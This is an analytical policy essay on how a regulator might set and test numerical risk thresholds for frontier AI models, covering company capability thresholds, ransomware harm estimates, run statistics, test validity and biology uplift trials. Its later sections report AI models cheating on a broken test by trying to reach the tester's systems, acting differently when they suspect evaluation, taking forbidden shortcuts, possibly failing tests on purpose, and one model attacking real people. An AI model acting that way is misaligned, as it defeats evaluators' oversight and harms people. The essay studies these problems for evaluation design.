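Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is between the two limits, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. This approach would suit the AI Office, which could then demand better safeguards for a model without having to ban it.

### The wording of company thresholds

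Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which they describe in words. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, but two of the three policies had already changed by then. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
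|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful software flaws automatically. Critical: builds new exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the engineering or synthesis itself |
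| Google, April 2026 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, for actors with low to medium resources. A new, lower level covers attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |

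None of these policies puts a number on "severe", "significantly" or "meaningful". They also use different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model's help with that of the tools of 2021, Google's with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons with the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if everybody agreed on the test results.

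Some thresholds may miss the danger because of how they are worded. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High cyber threshold for requiring automation, since a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything.

A few companies have thresholds that are closer to being testable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists those of several smaller developers, including Magic. Magic's threshold is met if a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could turn most of that into a specification, but would still need to choose a number for "substantial".

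Anthropic dropped the undecided cyber category from its main policy in February 2026, though Jackson and colleagues point out that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for cyber attacks. The gap in the main policy had an effect that April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on The Last Ones, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, according to Anterola and colleagues.

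Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the company had acknowledged that many models already met this wording if it was taken literally. It says the new wording follows the actual threat more closely. That may well be true, but a company that changes a threshold after its models appear to meet it will have trouble convincing outsiders that the new one is more accurate.

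The required response has changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, but if five companies release similar models, each can say that its own adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use their competitors' recklessness to excuse their own. The AI Office could avoid this by measuring every model against the same no-AI baseline.

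### An estimate of $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues try to put the companies' cyber thresholds on one scale, the expected harm a model adds each year. They start from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year and divide this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they assume 500,000 attempts, a 20% success rate and a cost of $550,000 per success, for a total of $55 billion.

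They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, and that 30% of the extra attempts succeed. The 50,000 extra attempts therefore add 50,000 × 0.3 × $550,000, or $8.25 billion. The ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model.

This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts and assumes that existing gangs' success rate stays the same. If those gangs also succeeded 30% of the time, ransomware against these firms would add $35.75 billion instead of $8.25 billion.

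Other choices make the estimate too high. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones, an undefended network, as the success rate against real firms. When they multiply the probabilities of the attack's steps, they get 8.4%, and they acknowledge they can't reconcile the two figures. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion. They also leave out everything AI does for defenders.

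To compare ways of releasing the model, they multiply the harm from each kind of attack by a number for each release condition:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

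The multiplier for vetted access depends on the attacker, because an unskilled criminal will rarely pass an identity check, while a foreign spy agency can pose as a legitimate customer.

For a limit of $1 billion, the model's exposure can be at most 1/67.9 of that under public access, or about 1.5%. If 1,000 equally harmful criminals would use the public version, the company would have to keep out all but about 15. Anterola and colleagues call this an audit target because nobody has shown that any access programme achieves it. An auditor would have to measure how often false identities pass the checks, how many accounts criminals steal, and how often users get around the monitoring.

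The $500 billion figure and the results on The Last Ones come from outside research. The authors chose the division into ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and every release multiplier. The audit target is 7.4% at the low end of GovAI's range ($100 billion) and 0.7% at the high end ($1 trillion).

The finding that estimated damage from public access exceeds $1 billion is more robust, since the assumed numbers of extra attempts would all have to be 68 times too high to reverse it. But the $1 billion threshold comes from a California law about damage from a single incident, while most of the estimated $67.9 billion comes from many small frauds over a year. A regulator would have to choose its own annual limit.

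The calculation also doesn't determine where to put a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose one at the first complete takeover of The Last Ones. By their own figures, a model that never completes it already adds $49.9 billion, about 50 times the limit. They say the threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures and marks a change in what models can do. That is a reasonable point at which to look more closely, but it doesn't mark where the risk becomes unacceptable.

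### Biology and automated research

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks and did not produce a number. They had no baseline, no published expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, and no test that several companies accept, that covers the whole attack and that still distinguishes between the best models.

They do describe a possible future threshold, which would apply if a simulation based on expert estimates gave at least a 10% chance that AI more than doubled an attacker's probability of success. Most of the increase would have to come from acquisition, formulation and delivery, where attackers usually fail.

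In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the company's threshold of 2. Both figures come from small samples and have no margins of error, so the second result does not show that the true factor was below 2.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper bases its threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm. Faster progress could make every other risk worse, and there is no record of past harm from it. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

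This combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the normal pace for "several months". Three months at that pace bring 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's requires double the normal pace, which over a year also brings 12 extra months of progress.

Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose 16 points in 134 days, from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, which is below the threshold of five times. The threshold seems lenient, since progress can more than double in speed without crossing it.

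The index can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more computing power could have the same effect. It also measures only past progress, and the model that crosses the threshold has not yet contributed to the research that will follow. Under Anthropic's July policy, the threshold is now crossed if the pace is double both what it would be without AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The threshold is also crossed if models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to put into practice.

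### What ten runs can show

Anterola and colleagues want stricter safeguards for any model whose rate of complete takeovers on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. This interval is a standard way to find which success rates are compatible with a small number of runs.

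The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten runs, it is the solution of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.25%. For one success in a thousand runs, it is 0.0025%. A model with a true success rate of zero could never produce a success, so any success puts the lower end above zero. The rule therefore amounts to requiring at least one completion, and one lucky run can satisfy it.

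For two successes in ten, the ends of the interval solve these equations:

Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.03

Upper end: (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.56

The true success rate could be 3% or 56%, so ten runs can barely distinguish a model that almost never succeeds from one that succeeds slightly more than half the time.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. After ten failures in a row, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 31%, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list success rates "below 0.05" for three models that failed 10 or 15 times. To support that claim with 95% one-sided confidence, testers need 59 failures in a row, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. At $85 a run, this would cost about $5,000.

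The number of runs also changes how strict the rule is:

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A provider that wanted its model to pass would run the test as few times as possible. Anterola and colleagues prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance. They prefer a rule triggered by a single success because a threshold such as a 5% success rate would be harder to defend. But choosing the number of runs also sets an implicit success-rate threshold. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule if its true success rate is about 7% with ten runs, or about 1% with 59.

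The AI Office should first decide which success rates matter, then calculate how many runs it needs to distinguish them. If it wants to act on a model that succeeds 20% of the time but not on one that succeeds 5% of the time, it could run the test 60 times and act on seven or more successes. It would then wrongly act on the 5% model about 3% of the time and miss the 20% model about as often. A model with a success rate in between could fall on either side of the threshold.

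Sixty runs on one network still measure success only on that network. If the Office wants to know about companies in general, some of the money would be better spent testing the model on other networks.

### False alarms, misses and warning margins

Those two error rates need not be equal. A false alarm deprives people of a useful model and costs its provider money, while a miss leaves a dangerous model in criminals' hands. If a needless restriction costs F, a miss costs M, and the model is dangerous with probability p, restricting it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is when p exceeds F/(F + M). If a false alarm costs €50 million and a miss costs €2 billion, the Office should restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 2.4%.

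A probability of 2.4% is hardly a "serious and substantiated concern", so the law would not let the Office demand mitigation at that point. It can still take cheaper steps early and save the costly ones for stronger evidence. For the test with 60 runs, it might set these rules in advance:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| 0–2 successes | Test again when the provider releases a major new version |
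| 3–6 successes | Repeat with a larger computing budget and ask for the provider's own results |
| 7 or more | Run a deeper test on a defended network and discuss safeguards with the provider |
| Deeper test confirms the danger | Consider a formal demand for mitigation or restriction |

A threshold also needs a warning margin, because models improve between tests. On one set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). At that rate, about 16 percentage points a month, the Office would need a warning at about 31% if the dangerous level were 80% and it tested every three months. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High level.

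Google sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and can move them if progress speeds up. Anthropic required a fixed sixfold safety buffer but dropped it in 2024 because it didn't think the science could justify a precise figure. A safety margin is useless if the score jumps from zero to the maximum, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network, so a warning on such a test should depend on partial progress.

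### Screening, and tests that work in one direction

The Office can't afford a deep test of every model. Suppose it supervises 40 models, of which four are dangerous. A screening test costs €2,000 per model, catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so it would flag about 11 models. Screening all 40 and then running a €120,000 uplift study on each flagged model would cost about €1.4 million, compared with €4.8 million for studying all 40. Even €1.4 million is nearly three times a lot's annual budget, so the Office would also have to rank the flagged models by risk.

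Dangerous models that the screening misses never reach the deeper test. If the deeper test catches 90% of those that do, the two stages together catch 86% of all dangerous models. The screening threshold should therefore be low, even if that means more false alarms. Google similarly runs lighter versions of its tests on updated models to confirm that they remain below a threshold.

Screening works best with tests of skills that an attacker needs. If a model with good tools and no safeguards can't exploit a simple software flaw, it probably can't carry out a whole attack through one. Passing such a test proves little, since the attack requires much more. Passing a test of a full takeover on a realistic, defended network can establish that a danger exists, but failing it doesn't rule the danger out.

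Companies often act because they can't rule out a danger. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

This is a sensible rule for a company deciding about its own product. For the Commission, a failed attempt to rule out a danger would justify more testing or a request for documents, but probably not a restriction. The AI Office needs at least one test per major risk that can show that a model is dangerous, and screening tests will not show this, however many it has.

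### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

A regulator rarely has just one test result. Jackson and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probability of each depends on the quantities that influence it. They find that existing cyber thresholds often rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios alone. Their example is phishing, which they break into measurable parts and then recombine into an estimate of risk.

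A small invented network shows how this could work for ransomware. Before testing, the AI Office believes there is a 20% chance that a model can take over a defended network. A model with this ability passes the test 90% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

The network then connects this ability to harm. Suppose that a model with the ability has a 60% chance of causing added harm above the limit under public access, and a 10% chance under vetted access. Also suppose that a model without it has a 2% chance in both cases. Once the model has passed the test, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 42% with public access and 8% with vetted access. If the Office acts when this probability reaches 25%, it would oppose public release but accept vetted access.

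Unlike a fixed score, a network allows incident reports, test results and safeguards to change the same probability. It can also represent links between steps, such as a skilled gang being more likely to succeed at all of them. But experts still have to supply most of the numbers, and a quantity that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers.

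Similar tests can also make the Office far too confident. If the model passes a second test with the same error rates, the calculation raises the probability from 69% to 95%. That is correct if the tests fail for different reasons, but a near copy of the first test adds almost no evidence. The modellers have to add such connections between tests to the network themselves.

### The case against numbers

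Anthropic's experience is the best argument against fixed numerical thresholds. The company gave up predefined tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its best tests changed too often. It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, but a regulator has to treat companies alike, so it would need to define what counts. The AI Office could keep its risk limit stable and replace the tests for it when they stop being useful.

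Companies are also tempted to produce low risk estimates when the threshold is a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that none of them can steer the total. Regulators can also check the estimates or make their own. Without a number set in advance, companies are tempted instead to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable.

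Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose makers can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues accept this in part and would limit the thresholds to certain harms, especially single events that cause great damage and for which no other company could be held responsible. A ransomware attack that spreads worldwide would fit better than thousands of small frauds, although those frauds make up most of Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion.

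The hardest objection to setting a limit on expected deaths or damage is moral. Such a limit implies that some loss of life and livelihood is acceptable, and people will disagree about how much. But anyone who releases a model already accepts some level of risk, usually without stating it. The AI Office's contractors can calculate which test score corresponds to $5 million of added harm, but the Commission should decide whether $5 million is the right limit. It could consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals.

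## Checking that the test measures the risk

Suppose a model takes over a simulated company network in nine of 60 runs, and the AI Office's rule calls for action at seven. The provider accepts the count but objects that the network is nothing like a real accounting firm's, so the result shows nothing about ransomware. The fixed procedure and the number of runs don't answer this objection, because they only ensure that another team would get a similar score, and a test can give consistent scores without measuring the risk correctly.

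The objection concerns validity, the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a test score. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that people should validate the inferences they draw from a score, not the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this view to scoring machine-written text. The same network test might be good evidence that a model can link many steps of an attack but poor evidence of how many firms a gang will extort.

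### Three inferences from score to decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treated validation as an argument. Whoever uses a score writes down every inference between the score and the decision, then looks for evidence for and against each one. The ransomware test needs at least three:

| Inference | In the ransomware example | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to a general ability | The model could take over similar networks about as often | It saw the solution in training, or the grading program counted failures as successes |
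| From the ability to the scenario | A gang with this model would take over more real firms | Real firms have staff who notice, or the gang can't use the model well |
| From the scenario to the decision | Restricting the model would prevent enough harm to justify the cost | Gangs could switch to another model that is just as good |

If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right only 51% of the time.

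*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI, using the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the model can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra requires little further evidence. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert requires much more, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. A test that can't support the broad claim may still support the narrow one, so the AI Office could benefit from making narrower claims. "This model can take over undefended networks of twenty machines" is easier to defend in court than "this model can carry out ransomware attacks", and may be enough to justify the next test.

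A vague concept also makes an inference hard to check. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the individual measurements. According to the paper, AI researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For ransomware, the broad concept might be "skill at evading defences", and the precise definition might be keeping a program running for an hour on a protected machine while an employee reads the alerts. Without that definition, two contractors could build different tests and both call them tests of evasion.

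### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be internally valid (accurate within the test), externally valid (a suitable guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducible. A provider can support internal validity by using large enough samples and statistical tests, repeating runs under varied conditions, and keeping test items out of training data. Evidence of external validity may include a description of how the test environment differs from the real one.

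Internal validity and reproducibility mainly support the inference from score to ability, and external validity supports the inference from ability to scenario. External validity is the weakest criterion, because a provider can largely meet it by describing the gaps between its test and the real world without closing them. None of the three criteria concerns the decision. The Code leaves that to the provider's own rules on acceptable risk, so the AI Office has to make that part of the argument itself.

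### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmarks come with little evidence for even the first inference. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended.

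More than a quarter of the benchmarks included tasks that the designers chose because they were easy to get, which can distort a score without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. Hacking puzzles have a similar problem, because each one is designed to have a solution, while a gang may face a firm with no usable flaw.

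The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out most of the tests that AI companies and government institutes built for dangerous capabilities. The review still gives the AI Office good reason to ask for evidence before it adopts a published benchmark, even a widely cited one.

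One way to check a test is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. Scores on a hacking test should correlate strongly with scores on other hacking tests and less strongly with scores on, say, a history exam. This is hard to show for AI models because newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate. A contractor could get around this by comparing two models of similar general ability, one of which had much more training in computer security. If both get the same score, the test probably measures general ability.

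### Novices in a real laboratory

The inference from ability to scenario is harder to check, and the best direct evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

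The main outcome was whether people completed three stages: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

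Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get started and get further. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The models' test results had suggested much more. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, roughly double the average for expert virologists. Zhang describes another 2025 comparison, on practical knowledge and troubleshooting, in which the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated expert level. Inferring from these scores that a novice with o3 would work like an expert would have been a serious mistake.

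The participants' records help explain the gap. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not notice these mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

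But the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the uncertainty around the estimate of 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true factor is above 2. The biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch is a 10% chance that AI more than doubles an attacker's success. The models did not necessarily cross it, because the threshold is for a whole attack and the trial's estimate is for a single task, but a regulator still shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as a finding of safety.

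Modellers should also be careful about where they enter the 1.42. Applying it to each of the three stages would give a combined factor of 2.9, whereas Hong and colleagues estimate 1.32 for completing all three.

### Large gains at the computer

Studies of work at a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

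The difference from the laboratory trial is most likely due to the task. A computer task is complete once the person enters a correct answer, while in a laboratory they still have to carry out the work, often over several days. The studies also measured different outcomes, and accuracy can rise fourfold without a comparable rise in the number of people who finish a long procedure. The age of the models and the participants' expertise can't explain the difference, because both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and both recruited novices, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

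Newer models probably explain part of the difference between older and newer computer studies. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 experts and students found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. A later trial measured a factor of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks also differed between studies, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the models.

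Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often beat the novices who were using them. A score for the model alone will exaggerate the danger if an attacker has to do the work by hand, while a study of people who type questions into the model will understate it if the model can do the work itself. Models are increasingly able to carry out cyber attacks themselves, as the complete takeovers of AISI's Zero Energy network show, so the AI Office shouldn't assume that the modest laboratory result carries over to ransomware. That result also doesn't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

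### The limits of trials with people

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of such trials, and lists nine methodological problems that a regulator might face in running more of them. Some are familiar from medicine. Criminals don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and skills differ. A trial can also cover only a few of the ways to cause harm, and finding no effect on one doesn't rule out an effect on the others.

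Other problems are worse in AI trials than in drug trials. Patients in a control group can rarely obtain an experimental drug, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, but four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Participants also know whether they have an AI model, so their expectations may affect the result. And people get better at using AI, so a trial with beginners may underestimate what the same people could do six months later.

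The models can change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison between the groups is still fair. But it measures the effect of a changing set of models, whereas the Commission would have to restrict a particular model.

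Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise in risk. If five successive models each raise attackers' success by 20% over the one before, each change looks small, but together they multiply success by about 2.5. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline without AI, like the one in SaferAI's risk models, avoids this problem.

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies, including guaranteed access to a fixed version of a model, shared libraries of tasks, and an amnesty after the study for people who broke the rules. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews may have missed problems that companies know about.

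Researchers disagree about what these studies are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that they should describe how AI changes people's work rather than aim for statistical tests, since regulators don't yet face yes-or-no decisions. That was reasonable for a small pilot in 2025. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to take a model off the market, and it can't judge from a good description alone whether the effect is large enough to justify doing so. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

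### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak capability elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Bean and colleagues describe a test in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely gave. Testers who tried each task once would probably have concluded that the models couldn't do it.

Training on test items inflates a model's score. This can happen even when a developer acts in good faith, because copies of popular benchmarks spread across the internet. For example, models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. Test designers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers search for the string.

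When successes are rare, small grading errors can substantially change a test's result. Under the rule of acting on seven successes in 60 runs, a model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger action about 3% of the time if grading were perfect. If the grading program wrongly passes one failed run in twenty, the measured success rate rises to nearly 10%, and the model triggers action about 37% of the time. An error in the other direction, such as rejecting an unusual but successful attack, could hide a dangerous model.

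A faulty task can make a model look less capable than it is, or more. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it, and even a capable model would have scored zero. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. If it had got in and found the answer, an automatic grader might have recorded a success. AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating, but treats its counts as a minimum because it misses some cases.

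Unrealistic test conditions can also bias a score in either direction. Leaving defenders out of a network makes an attack easier than it would be in practice, and banning tools that any gang could download makes it harder. Testers can't assume that these errors cancel out, so they should estimate the direction of each one separately.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

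A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's own audit suggests that it sometimes does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that the model's awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the behaviour got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the results.

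peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect by adding one line to a prompt, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and its author calls it tentative. Such measurements are expensive, so peralice tested only one change to the prompt.

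A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

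Test awareness is most damaging to tests of tendencies, which measure what a model chooses to do. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will measure a rate of about 1.8%, less than a tenth of the rate in real use. More runs would reduce the random error in that measurement but would not bring it closer to 20%.

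Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model suspecting it is being tested, because suspicion doesn't give it skills it lacks. A model that breaks into a protected network without cheating is able to do so, whatever it believed at the time. Failures are harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might fail on purpose. The ransomware tests mostly measure ability, so a model's successes on them are still good evidence. The AI Office's contractors working on loss of control face a bigger problem, because they mainly need to know what a model will do when it thinks nobody is checking.

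### Do cyber tests capture real-world risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators can't judge risk from a model's ability alone, even if they measure it accurately. They also need to know whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this approach to models acting as hackers' assistants and rated the risk as moderate because the models gave attackers little practical advantage. The models complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate.

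Adoption can matter as much as ability, and no hacking test measures it. In the invented ransomware example, a model that raises the chance of getting into a network from 50% to 65% adds $6 million of harm a year if every gang uses it, but $0.6 million if one gang in ten does. With a limit of $5 million, the model would be acceptable unless more than four gangs in five adopted it.

Later work addresses part of the criticism. SaferAI's risk models include the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, so a test score is only one input. Google DeepMind's framework measures the cost of an attack, which is similar to the economic measures Lukošiūtė and Swanda call for. Their finding of moderate accuracy is also out of date, since models now take over whole simulated networks for less than $500.

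SaferAI's experts estimate how AI changes the number of attacks, but they have little data on which criminals use which models, or why. A regulator can't wait for such data, because the harm will have happened by the time the data shows widespread use. The AI Office could report its results for several levels of adoption, such as 10%, 50% and 100% of gangs using AI, and then look for evidence about which level is closest to the real one.

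### From the estimate to the decision

Before deciding whether to restrict a model, the Commission needs to consider what alternatives are available as well as the estimated harm. If gangs can download another model that is just as capable, a restriction may inconvenience legitimate users and prevent few attacks. The Commission might still act, so that each company can't use the others' models as an excuse, but then it should justify the restriction by the combined effect of restricting all of them.

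The test also has to cover the same period as the risk. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they might exploit it in a few years. For a model available only through a company's website, measuring what users can do today may be enough, because the company can tighten access later. Nobody can recall open weights, so deciding whether to release them requires an estimate of what people will eventually learn to do with them.

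Finally, using a test can change what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues count the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. If providers respond to a hacking test by training their models to refuse its tasks, security staff might lose a useful tool, while a gang that got around the refusals would be as dangerous as before.

### Checks before relying on a test

Before the AI Office bases a decision on an instrument, it could have its contractors do the following:

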